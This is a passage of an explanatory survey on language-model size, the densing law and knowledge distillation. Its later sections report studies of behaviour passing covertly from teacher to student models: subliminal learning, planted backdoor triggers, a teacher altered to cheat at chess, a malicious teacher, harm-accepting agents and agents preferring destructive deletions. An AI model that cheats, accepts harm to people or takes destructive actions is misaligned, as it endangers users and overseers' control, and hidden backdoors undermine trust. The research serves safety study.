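OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the sizes that would settle the first forecast, so Li's bands are the best check available. They are 0.6 to 6.3 trillion parameters for GPT-5 and 0.3 to 2.7 trillion for Claude Opus 4.1. Erdil's figure for GPT-4, 1.8 trillion, falls inside both, so the forecast could be right or wrong. Open models took longer to pass that figure than Erdil expected the frontier as a whole to take. The largest open model in Li's collection, which runs to June 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters, and Kimi K3 passed 1.8 trillion the following month.

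The second forecast runs until 2028 and looks right so far. Li's central estimate rises from 2.0 trillion parameters for GPT-5 to 4.7 trillion for GPT-5.5, a little more than double.

The shrinkage that Erdil started from is harder to confirm. GPT-4 answered 68.6% of Li's questions and GPT-4o 65.4%, which on the revised line correspond to about 620 and 390 billion parameters. GPT-4o would then be about a third smaller than GPT-4, rather than the seven-eighths Erdil had estimated. The uncertainty bands around these two numbers include Erdil's figures, though only just for GPT-4. By both methods, OpenAI's newer and better model was the smaller one.

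### The densing law

If small models keep catching up with larger ones, how fast are they doing it? Xiao and colleagues proposed an answer in 2024 that they called the densing law. They defined a model's capability density as

density = effective size / actual size

where the effective size is the number of parameters that a model from a fixed reference family would need to get the same test scores. A model with 7 billion parameters that does as well as a 14-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. Across 29 open models, they found that the highest density available doubled about every 3.3 months. At that rate, it would grow about twelvefold in a year, and a 7-billion-parameter model could match one with 87 billion from a year before.

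Benjamin and Lawrence doubt the result. Xiao and colleagues based the effective sizes on a family of their own very small models, so the effective size of any large model is an extrapolation. Benjamin and Lawrence also argue that the study leaves obvious confounders uncontrolled and that its statistics make the trend look firmer than it is. They further object that the law accounts for parameters but not compute, so the trend might come only from developers using more compute to train small models. This overtraining alone would raise density, even if nobody had learned to train models more efficiently.

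Li's own example also casts doubt on the exact rate. Li illustrates the law with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on general benchmarks. That tenfold gain in about three years is a doubling roughly every 11 months, much slower than the law's rate.

But few people dispute the direction of the trend, at least for some abilities. Li collected developers' published results on four well-known tests and estimated how much scores on each test had risen per month among open models of the same size.

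| Test | Models | Variation explained by size (R²) | Change per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science problems | 30 | 0.52 | +1.99 points |
| MMLU-Pro: exam questions | 25 | 0.69 | +0.82 points |
| MMLU: exam questions | 30 | 0.71 | +0.58 points |
| SimpleQA: short factual questions | 10 | 0.90 | +0.03 points |

Scores at a fixed model size have risen faster the more a test depends on reasoning, and parameter count predicts those scores less well. On Li's own questions, which test recall, the gain among 100 open models from September 2023 to June 2026 was 0.13 points a month, too small to distinguish from zero. If recall had followed the densing law, the gain would have been about 1.3 points a month. Benjamin and Lawrence tested this finding by adjusting for developer and model family and by leaving out the landmark models, and it held each time.

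Li presents it as a falsification of the densing law. Benjamin and Lawrence object that the law was never meant to cover the recall of rare facts, and they seem to be right. Better data and training can teach a model ways to reason that take up less room, but they can't reduce the 9 bits needed to record an arbitrary year. Letting a model reason before it answers raised scores on Li's questions by only 2.3 points on average and did not raise them on the hardest tier, which suggests that reasoning helps a model retrieve facts it has already stored.

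Li's result does not rule out some improvement in how efficiently models store facts. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is 0.33 points a month, which is equivalent to making a model about 1.8 times larger each year. That is far below the elevenfold yearly gain that Li's test assumed for the densing law.

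## 2025: Small models trained on the output of large reasoning models

Part of the rapid gain in small models' reasoning came from distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs. Hinton and colleagues described the modern method in 2015. Ten years later, developers could use reasoning models as teachers, which write out long intermediate working before they answer. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) describes distillation as the standard way to train the smaller models in a family, based on reports from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral. A student trained this way can beat much larger models at mathematics, and its parameter count does not reflect the teacher's contribution.

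### Three forms of distillation

In ordinary pretraining, a model learns only which token came next in a text. A teacher can supply a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose that the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and that the teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 9% and Melbourne 1%. The student can then learn which wrong answers are plausible as well as which answer is right. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

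loss = τ² × Σ p_T(a) × log[p_T(a) / p_S(a)]

The sum covers every token a in the vocabulary, and p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities. If the student gives the three cities 60%, 30% and 10%, the loss is 0.23, and it falls to zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. A temperature τ above 1 evens out both sets of probabilities before the comparison, so unlikely tokens carry more weight. At τ = 2, the teacher's probabilities become about 70%, 22% and 7%. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best students came from a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

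To match probabilities, a developer needs the teacher's full set of probabilities for every token, and both models have to split text into the same tokens. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out that the strongest teachers usually meet neither condition.

A developer who can only send prompts to the teacher and read its answers can still fine-tune a student on them, even if the teacher belongs to a competitor. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that each target is then a single token with a probability of 100%, so the loss reduces to the ordinary loss for predicting text. However, the answers combine the teacher's decisions with its style, and a small student has to learn both at once.

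Both methods usually train the student on text that it did not write. In use, it has to continue its own text, including its own mistakes. On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the answer. The teacher then reads the answer and gives its own probability for each token. *Muted Distillation* (2026) gives the resulting score for a token as

score = log p_T(token) − log p_S(token)

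If the student gives a token a probability of 40% and the teacher gives it 4%, the score is −2.3, and training makes that token less likely. If the teacher gives it 80%, the score is +0.7, and training makes it more likely. On average, this reduces a KL divergence with the roles of the two models reversed. This penalizes the student for writing things the teacher would not write, but not for leaving out some of the things the teacher would write.

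Versions of on-policy distillation differ in how much access to the teacher model they need. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) describes one version that compares the teacher's and student's probabilities across the whole vocabulary at every position, and another that compares them only for the student's most likely tokens. The most widely used version needs only the teacher's probability for the token the student wrote. Many companies do not provide even that for their closed models, according to *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026). Researchers have therefore also developed versions that judge the student's answers against text from the teacher, such as those in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026).

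### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. R1 started from the same pretrained model as DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion total parameters, and learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning. In this training, a model writes many answers to problems with known solutions and receives a reward for each correct one.

DeepSeek then fine-tuned six smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on 800,000 samples generated with R1. The students received no reinforcement learning of their own. To find out whether a small model could do as well without a teacher, DeepSeek also took Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, the base model of one of the students, and trained it directly with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives these results:

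| Model | Training for reasoning | AIME 2024: competition mathematics | GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science | LiveCodeBench: programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | mainly reinforcement learning | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Qwen 32B | reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Qwen 32B | distillation | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Llama 70B | distillation | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
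| Qwen 14B | distillation | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Llama 8B | distillation | 50.4% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 7B | distillation | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen 1.5B | distillation | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | none | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

The 32-billion-parameter model scored almost 26 points higher on AIME, a mathematics test, when trained by distillation than when trained by reinforcement learning. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but was well behind it in science and programming. GPT-4o also wrote out much less of its reasoning. On a larger set of competition problems, it averaged 711 tokens per answer, compared with 8,793 for R1.

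Among the four Qwen students, scores rose with size on all three tests. Across the two families, size predicted scores less reliably, since the Llama student with 70 billion parameters scored slightly below the Qwen student with 32 billion on AIME. All six students had the same teacher, so the difference probably comes from what the base models had already learned.

The large gap between distillation and reinforcement learning may partly reflect how well DeepSeek's particular run went. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the same R1 student with a version of Qwen2.5-32B that other researchers trained with a newer reinforcement learning method. On three easier sets of mathematics problems, that version averaged 93.6% and the R1 student 91.4%. Mistral found only a small advantage for distillation in a 24-billion-parameter model, which averaged 60.7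 after distillation and 58.9 after reinforcement learning. These results don't settle how far ahead distillation is when both methods are done well, but a small model clearly gains a great deal from a strong teacher.

One possible explanation is that the teacher supplies ways of solving problems that the student would rarely find on its own. Reinforcement learning can reward only answers that the model already sometimes produces. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tests this by giving several versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B many attempts at each problem. The version distilled from R1 solved more problems than the base model no matter how many attempts both had, whereas reinforcement learning was limited by what the base model could already solve.

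### Qwen3's small models and the cost of training them

Alibaba used distillation for most of its Qwen3 family, released in 2025. It put its largest models through four stages of post-training, then used two of them, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, to teach six smaller ones. The smaller models first trained on text from the teacher models and then went through on-policy distillation. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) directly compares this second phase with reinforcement learning. Alibaba applied each method separately to the 8-billion-parameter model that had finished the first phase, using only mathematics and programming questions.

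| Training of Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's text only | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | not given |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better scores than reinforcement learning while using a tenth of the chip time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the shorter training time to the amount of feedback. In reinforcement learning, the model may write thousands of tokens before receiving a single reward, while in distillation a teacher model rates every token.

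Alibaba also reported the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning left this share unchanged on both AIME tests, while distillation raised it from 90.0% to 93.3% on one and from 83.3% to 86.7% on the other. This fits the idea that a teacher widens the range of problems a student can solve, but each test has only 30 problems, so each increase is just one more problem solved.

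The finished Qwen3-4B scored 73.8% on AIME 2024, slightly more than the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. Alibaba used the same two-phase method for the small models described in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), which handle images as well as text.

### How a student's loss depends on its teacher

Results like these do not show how good a teacher should be or when distillation is worth its cost. To study these questions, Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. The students learned by matching the teacher's probabilities from the start of pretraining. The researchers fitted the results of 697 runs with this formula:

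L_S = L_T + L_T^−c₀ × [1 + (L_T / (d × L₀))^(1/f)]^(−c₁f) × (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ

L_S is the student's loss, L_T the teacher's loss, N_S the student's parameter count and D_S the number of tokens it trains on. L₀ is the loss that the same student would reach through ordinary training on as many tokens:

L₀ = 1.220 + (3,355/N_S^0.408 + 18,186/D_S^0.431)^0.452

The other values are A = 2,243, B = 24,181, α = 0.321, β = 0.637, γ = 0.764, c₀ = 2.549, c₁ = 522.6, d = 1.315 and f = 0.090.

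The last bracket in the formula for L_S shrinks as the student grows or trains on more text, which brings the student's loss closer to the teacher's. The factors before it determine how hard the teacher is to imitate. The teacher's parameter count does not appear in the formula. Busbridge and colleagues found that teachers of different sizes with the same loss produced equally good students, so a small teacher trained on a lot of text can replace a large one.

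For a student with 1 billion parameters, the formulas predict the following losses.

| Training tokens | Ordinary training | Teacher loss 2.3 | Teacher loss 2.1 | Teacher loss 1.9 | Teacher loss 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 2.37 | 2.36 | 2.29 | 2.26 | 2.25 |
| 200 billion | 2.20 | 2.31 | 2.19 | 2.18 | 2.21 |
| 2 trillion | 2.13 | 2.30 | 2.15 | 2.13 | 2.18 |

With 200 billion tokens, improving the teacher's loss from 2.3 to 1.9 lowers the student's loss from 2.31 to 2.18. Improving the teacher's loss further, to 1.7, raises the student's loss to 2.21, slightly worse than ordinary training. Researchers call this the capacity gap. As a teacher improves, its probabilities become harder for a weak student to match, and eventually this outweighs the benefit of better targets. Busbridge and colleagues reproduced the effect in a simplified mathematical model, where a stronger teacher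 uses part of its limited capacity on patterns the student cannot represent, leaving less for patterns the student can represent.

The capacity gap also appeared in their experiments with language models, but the right-hand column of the table extrapolates beyond those experiments. According to their formula, even their largest model could not reach a loss of 1.7 with unlimited text. The row for 2 trillion tokens is also an extrapolation.

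The benefit of distillation shrinks as the student trains on more text. All four teachers give a lower loss than ordinary training at 20 billion tokens, but none gives a clear advantage at 2 trillion. Larger students need more tokens before ordinary training catches up. Distillation therefore saves compute only if the student's training stops before that point, and only if the teacher already exists or has other uses. If a developer has to train a teacher for only one student, it would do better to use all the compute to train the student directly.

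DeepSeek and Alibaba met the second condition, since they had already built their teacher models as products. It is less clear how far the rest of the law applies to them. Busbridge and colleagues trained on general English web text, and most of their models did little better than chance on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. They also did not test DeepSeek's method of training on text generated by the teacher, although they expect their broader findings to hold for it.

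A student can also outperform its teacher. In some of their runs, a student larger than its teacher reached a lower loss than the teacher did, which the formula cannot reproduce because it always adds something to L_T. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a student with 0.6 billion parameters outperformed its 8-billion-parameter teacher on a set of logic puzzles after training with a modified form of on-policy distillation. The standard form broke down partway through training and left the student worse than the teacher.

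### What the student's own figures leave out

Several versions of Qwen2.5-32B have the same number of parameters and the same pretraining text but different post-training. On AIME 2024, Alibaba's instruction-tuned version scores 18.8%, the version DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning scores 47.0%, and the version trained on R1's output scores 72.6%. The formula C ≈ 6ND gives the same pretraining compute for all three.

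Adding the compute for distillation hardly changes the total. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, so pretraining the 8-billion-parameter model took about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Distillation took 1,800 GPU hours, which is at most 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP on a chip that performs 10^15 operations per second, or 0.4% of the pretraining compute. Distillation raised the AIME 2024 score from 55.0% to 74.4%, because the student could draw on a teacher trained with far more compute. Pretraining Qwen3-32B, one of the two teachers, took about 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP, four times as much as pretraining the student. How much of the teacher's compute to count towards the student is a separate problem, particularly when one teacher has many students.

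The teacher can also be a group of models. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained eight models with 300 million parameters each on the same 200 million tokens and averaged their predictions. They then trained a single 300-million-parameter student on a mixture of the original text and text generated by the group. The student kept 83% of the group's improvement over the best single model of that size. Its loss was also lower than the limit they had predicted for a single model of any size trained on the original text alone. The student has one-eighth as many parameters as the whole group.

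The teacher and the student's base model can come from different companies. Alibaba or Meta pretrained the base models that DeepSeek then trained on R1's output. DeepSeek included both the teacher and the base model in the students' names, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which parameter and token counts don't show.

A base model may even have learned from a reasoning model without its developer intending it, because pretraining data can include text written by such models. To account for this possibility, DeepSeek repeated its reinforcement learning experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach a small model some reasoning without any such text, though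 a model of about the same size trained on R1's output, built on a newer base model, scored 55.5%.

For safety researchers, an unrecorded teacher matters for more than ability, since a student can also take on some of its teacher's behaviour.

### What transfers poorly and what student size still limits

R1's students learned mathematics much better than some of R1's other skills. Alibaba tested R1 and its 32-billion-parameter student alongside its own models:

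| Test | DeepSeek-R1 | R1's 32B student | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.8 | 72.6 | 76.0 |
| AIME 2024 in 55 languages | 73.5 | 44.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval: following precise instructions | 83.3 | 72.5 | 85.0 |
| Multi-IF: instructions over several turns, in 8 languages | 67.7 | 31.3 | 71.2 |
| BFCL: using software tools | 56.9 | 53.5 | 68.1 |

The student scores 7 points below R1 on the original AIME problems but 29 points below when the problems are translated. Its score on Multi-IF is less than half of R1's. Qwen3-8B does much better on both with a quarter of the student's parameters, so the student's size cannot be the main cause of these gaps. The choice of training material is a more likely cause. Alibaba gave its students examples both with and without long reasoning, and had also pretrained them on text in 119 languages. A student learns the skills needed for its distillation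 data, so a high mathematics score is weak evidence of its other skills.

Other limits do depend on size. The five smaller dense Qwen3 models are useful for seeing this because they went through the same distillation process.

| Model | AIME 2024 | IFEval | GPQA Diamond | INCLUDE: regional knowledge in 44 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10.7 | 59.2 | 27.9 | 35.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 | 72.5 | 40.1 | 51.8 |
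| Qwen3-4B | 73.8 | 81.9 | 55.9 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.0 | 85.0 | 62.0 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.3 | 85.4 | 64.0 | 71.7 |
| Qwen3-32B (a teacher) | 81.4 | 85.0 | 68.4 | 73.7 |

The 4-billion-parameter student is within 8 points of Qwen3-32B on competition mathematics and within about 3 on instruction following. It trails by 12 points on regional knowledge and by 12.5 on graduate-level science, which requires knowledge as well as reasoning. These larger gaps are consistent with the limit on how many facts each parameter can store, which a better teacher cannot raise. Reasoning also drops sharply in the smallest models. The 0.6-billion-parameter student solves about one AIME problem in ten.

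Busbridge and colleagues found a similar limit on how far distillation can reduce loss. With unlimited text and the best possible teacher, their law gives a distilled student almost exactly the same loss as ordinary training would. The formula for ordinary training puts this lowest loss at about 2.53 for a model with 100 million parameters, 2.08 for 1 billion and 1.78 for 10 billion. Distillation can bring a student close to the lowest loss for its size with much less text, but going below that requires more parameters.

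## 2025–2026: Which behaviours a student takes from its teacher

Distillation can pass on a teacher's behaviour as well as its abilities, even when nothing in the training text shows that behaviour. Researchers first demonstrated this in 2025 with teachers and students built from the same base model. By late 2026, several groups had also found it between models from different companies, usually in a weaker form. Students with the same parameter count can therefore behave differently if they had different teachers, and their training text may not show why.

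### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in 2025 under the name subliminal learning, and the journal *Nature* published their work the following year. Their best-known experiment uses a harmless trait:

1. The researchers instruct a model to love owls. This model is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers, and throw away any answer that contains anything else.
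3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, without the instruction, on the remaining lists.
4. They ask this student to name its favourite animal.

Although it has trained only on numbers, the student names owls more often than the original model does. But transfer depends on the base model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that the preference did not transfer when the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model.

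In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) measured the effect in Pythia-160M, an open model with 160 million parameters. They trained thousands of students on numbers generated by teachers with a favourite animal, and control students on numbers generated by the unmodified model. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students gave their teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. The median increase among those students was 35 percentage points.

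### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect with an argument about gradients, the directions in which training moves a model's weights. Suppose that teacher and student start from the same weights, and that fine-tuning then moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ_T. On any input, this changes the teacher's output by about JΔ_T, where J is a matrix giving the effect of each weight on the output. The student has not moved yet, so JΔ_T is also the gap between the two models' outputs. One training step to reduce the squared gap moves the student's weights by

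Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T

where η is a positive number that sets the size of the step. To compare the directions of the two movements, one multiplies them together:

Δ_S · Δ_T = η |JΔ_T|² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whether the inputs are lists of numbers or anything else. If the teacher took a small step towards naming owls more often, the student's step also makes the student more likely to name owls, or at worst leaves that likelihood unchanged.

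If the student and teacher start from different weights, most of the gap between their outputs comes from unrelated differences. The student's J is also different, so the product is no longer a square and can be negative. Transfer is still possible, but the argument no longer guarantees it.

The proof covers only one small step, and real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) studies a longer run in a small network for recognising handwritten digits. The student learns only from teacher outputs that do not stand for digits. On 78% of steps, the student's update pointed at least slightly towards better digit recognition. The average agreement was only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction. Yet the student ended up recognising 55% of digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

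*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers another explanation, in which the teacher scrambles its bias into the numbers much as a random network would. Only a student with the same internal structure could then recover the bias from the numbers, so the teacher and student would need to share starting weights. Tang and colleagues tested this by varying what the two had in common.

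| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, training text in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters | 18% | 1.9 |
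| Pythia and OLMo, two different designs | 14% | 2.5 |

Chance alone would seldom put more than 5% of students in the middle column, so some transfer occurs even between models with different weights, sizes and designs, though it is far weaker. The median increase falls from 35 points when teacher and student share the whole model to 6 when they share only the starting weights and the order of the training text differs. OLMo models that shared training text but not starting weights showed slightly more transfer than those that shared starting weights but not text.

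Part of the signal is how often the teacher writes each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced every number with one drawn at random according to the teacher's frequencies, Pythia students still showed 40% to 92% of the original effect, but OLMo students showed only 5% to 36%. All these models are small and have had no post-training, so the percentages may not apply to commercial models.

### Skills, cheating and the amount of data

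Favourite animals are simple traits that a short instruction can produce. Dubiński and colleagues tried to transfer more complicated ones. They fine-tuned a teacher to count letters in lists of words, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 95.2%. They then trained a student on the teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated requests, after removing any that mentioned counting or spelling. The student's accuracy rose to 59.8%, higher than any instruction they tried achieved.

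In another experiment, researchers altered a teacher's internal activity so that it cheated in a chess game it could not win fairly. Students trained on this teacher's number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of teachers without this tendency tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games.

The third skill was predicting the output of an arbitrary function, a small neural network with random weights. The student accounted for 38% of the variation in the function's output, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. It did this only when trained on the teacher's probabilities for many possible tokens at each position. A student trained only on the tokens the teacher had chosen learned the format of the answers but nothing about the function.

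The amount of training data also affects what a student takes on. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, gave teachers 16 different favourite animals and trained students on their number sequences. With 1,000 examples, the student's preference for the teacher's animal rose more than its preference for any other in only 2 of the 16 cases. With 40,000 examples, this happened in 14. Repeating a small set of examples did not have the same effect as adding new ones.

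Dong and colleagues found a similar pattern with a teacher instructed to be malicious. Automatic judges rated 2.0% of a control student's answers as unsafe. For students of the malicious teacher, the share was 10.7% after 10,000 examples, 23.0% after 20,000 and 33.7% after 40,000. The students' views on open questions had changed, but they were about as likely as before to open with a refusal when given a plainly harmful request. A safety test on a small trial run would have missed most of this change, and a test that only counted refusals would have missed it at any scale.

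### Two teachers with opposite tendencies

Number sequences are artificial training text, but companies usually distil from useful answers. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026; a different Tang) used science questions and students from other model families.

Tang and Yen trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on the same 22 short scenarios. One learned to accept a risk of harm to people in pursuit of a goal, and the other learned to avoid it. Both answered science and mathematics questions with step-by-step reasoning. They kept only questions that every version of the teacher could answer correctly, so the students all received the same questions and correct answers. The text contained no harmful requests or refusals.

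They tested the students on ManagerBench, in which a model running an operation has to choose between meeting its goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. Harm avoidance is the share of cases in which the model avoids the risk.

| Version of the teacher | Teacher's own harm avoidance | Qwen2.5-7B student | Granite-4.1-8B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-avoiding | 56.3% | 58.7% | 51.5% |
| Unmodified | 50.6% | 45.6% | 44.7% |
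| Harm-accepting | 24.9% | 31.0% | 28.1% |
| Gap between the two modified versions | 31.4 points | 27.7 points | 23.5 points |

The gap between the students is 75% to 90% as large as the gap between their teachers. Granite is an IBM model, so the result does not depend on the models having the same developer. Both groups of students also improved at exam questions, and a developer who checked only those scores would have had no reason to prefer either teacher. The harm-avoiding students also gave up their goals more often when only property was at risk, which suggests that they were more cautious in general.

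To find where the signal lay, Tang and Yen looked for divergence tokens, where the teacher that wrote the answer would choose the token that appears and the other teacher would choose a different one. These make up about 2% of the text and are mostly ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Leaving them out of training reduced the gap by 28% in Qwen2.5-7B and 64% in Granite, compared with leaving out the same number of random tokens.

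Having another model rewrite the answers did not remove the difference either. Across all nine combinations of rewriting model and student, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher remained the more cautious of the two. The rewriting model also influenced the student, in effect acting as a second teacher. A Qwen2.5-7B student trained on the unmodified teacher's answers became 14.5 points less harm-avoiding than the untrained model if Ministral-8B had rewritten them, and 18.6 points more harm-avoiding if Granite had.

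The tendency also passed to the student through on-policy distillation, with smaller gaps of 7.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 9.1 for Granite. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. A teacher that scores only what the student writes should mainly affect behaviour that the student already shows.

Tang and Yen repeated the main experiment with Mistral-Small-3.2-24B as the teacher. Its two versions differed by 26.8 points in harm avoidance, nearly as much as the Qwen versions, but their students differed less, and the Granite students hardly differed. The cause is unknown, so a developer cannot yet predict from the teacher alone how much of a tendency a student will take on.

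On HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which test whether a model refuses harmful requests, the students' scores did not differ consistently by teacher. This is only weak evidence that refusals do not transfer, because the two Qwen teachers barely differed on those tests. But the results show that a change in how a model weighs harm against its goals can pass to a student without appearing in a standard refusal test.

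### Planted refusals often fail to transfer

A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model to appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. A backdoor is a harder test of transfer than a general tendency because the model behaves normally on all other prompts.

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, planted a harmless backdoor in teacher models, so that a trigger made them refuse ordinary requests. The teachers refused at least 98.5% of the time when the trigger was present. The researchers then trained students on 3,000 ordinary questions, none chosen to set off the backdoor. Some students trained on the teacher's written answers, and others learned to match its probabilities for 1,000 possible tokens at each position. The table shows the share of prompts with the trigger that each student refused.

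| Student | Before training | Trained on written answers | Trained to match probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Gemma-2B | 1.5% | 0.0% | 56.5% |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 1.5% | 85.5% |

On a prompt without the trigger, a teacher with a backdoor writes much the same answer as a teacher with no backdoor. The student can therefore learn almost nothing about the backdoor from the written text, but the full probabilities contain small traces of it. The table shows results for the trigger that transferred best, which consists of words common in the training text. The other triggers worked in 6.5% to 46% of cases after probability matching.

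Within each family, the larger student took on more of the backdoor, but only the larger student has the same base model as the teacher, so these results don't establish a size trend. Most of them also come from a single training run.

A general improvement passed on more easily. Mansurov and colleagues trained other teachers on science exam questions, then trained students on number sequences those teachers generated. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Qwen3-0.6B rose from 50.0% to 56.3%, whereas numbers from an ordinary teacher lowered its score slightly. On GPQA, a harder test, it gained 3.5 points, compared with 2.0 from an ordinary teacher's numbers. A student can thus do better on a test because its teacher trained on that test, and searching the student's own training text for the test questions would find none.

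In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) asked whether a student's backdoor came from its teacher. They put the trigger in 150 of the 3,000 distillation prompts, then compared distilled students with others trained on the same prompts without a teacher. Their measure, selectivity, is the rate at which the trigger causes a refusal minus the average rate for six similar strings. A value of 1 would mean that the trigger always works and the similar strings never do.

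| Student, with the trigger at the end of the prompt | With a teacher | Without a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Gemma, 1 billion | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 0.51 | 0.01 |

The Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor from the 150 examples alone, and the teacher added little. The Qwen student learned it only with a teacher's help, possibly because it is the smallest, though its pretraining also differs from that of the others. When the trigger appeared at random places in the prompt instead, the teacher made a clear difference for the Llama and Gemma students, but the Qwen students did not learn the backdoor selectively.

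The student's training prompts also determined where the trigger worked. Gemma teachers trained with the trigger at the end of the prompt still refused 44% to 89% of the time when it appeared in the middle. Their students, trained on prompts with the trigger only at the end, refused 10% to 14% of the time when it appeared elsewhere, so testing the teacher would have overestimated how often the student refused.

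Sumit and colleagues found no transfer in any family when no distillation prompt contained the trigger, even though their students learned partly from probabilities. The earlier study's 85.5% may differ because the two groups counted refusals differently. Sumit and colleagues counted only answers that began with the exact planted sentence. Mansurov and colleagues also tried exact matching, and it gave 0% for every student because the students refused in their own words. Differences in the triggers and training losses may also have contributed to the disagreement.

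Training a student only on written text does not fully prevent transfer either. Dubiński and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes the model answer in a different language when the prompt contains a certain kind of name. A student that learned from the teacher's probabilities on number sequences switched language on 23.5% of such prompts and on none of the others. They also report transfer through sampled numbers alone, but with 4.5 million sequences, 1,500 times as many examples as Mansurov and colleagues used.

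### Agents that delete too readily

An agent is a model that acts through software tools, so an unwanted habit can do direct damage. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher agent to prefer destructive actions, such as deleting a file, to reversible ones, such as archiving it. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for 60 safe tasks that did not call for deletion. The researchers discarded every plan that mentioned deletion or anything like it and trained students on the rest.

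The students faced 100 tasks where either a destructive or a reversible action was reasonable. Llama students with 8 billion parameters chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Part of that increase came from distillation itself, which taught the students to act at once instead of looking into the problem, regardless of the teacher's habit. Students of a teacher trained to prefer reversible actions still chose a destructive one in 6.9% of trials on the same tasks and in the same format.

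A second test therefore let the agents investigate first and then carried out their commands. The share that acted destructively first was 24.9% for students of the destructive teacher, 4.9% for students of the reversible one and 3.2% for the original model. The 20-point difference between the two groups of students is the best estimate of the effect of the habit itself.

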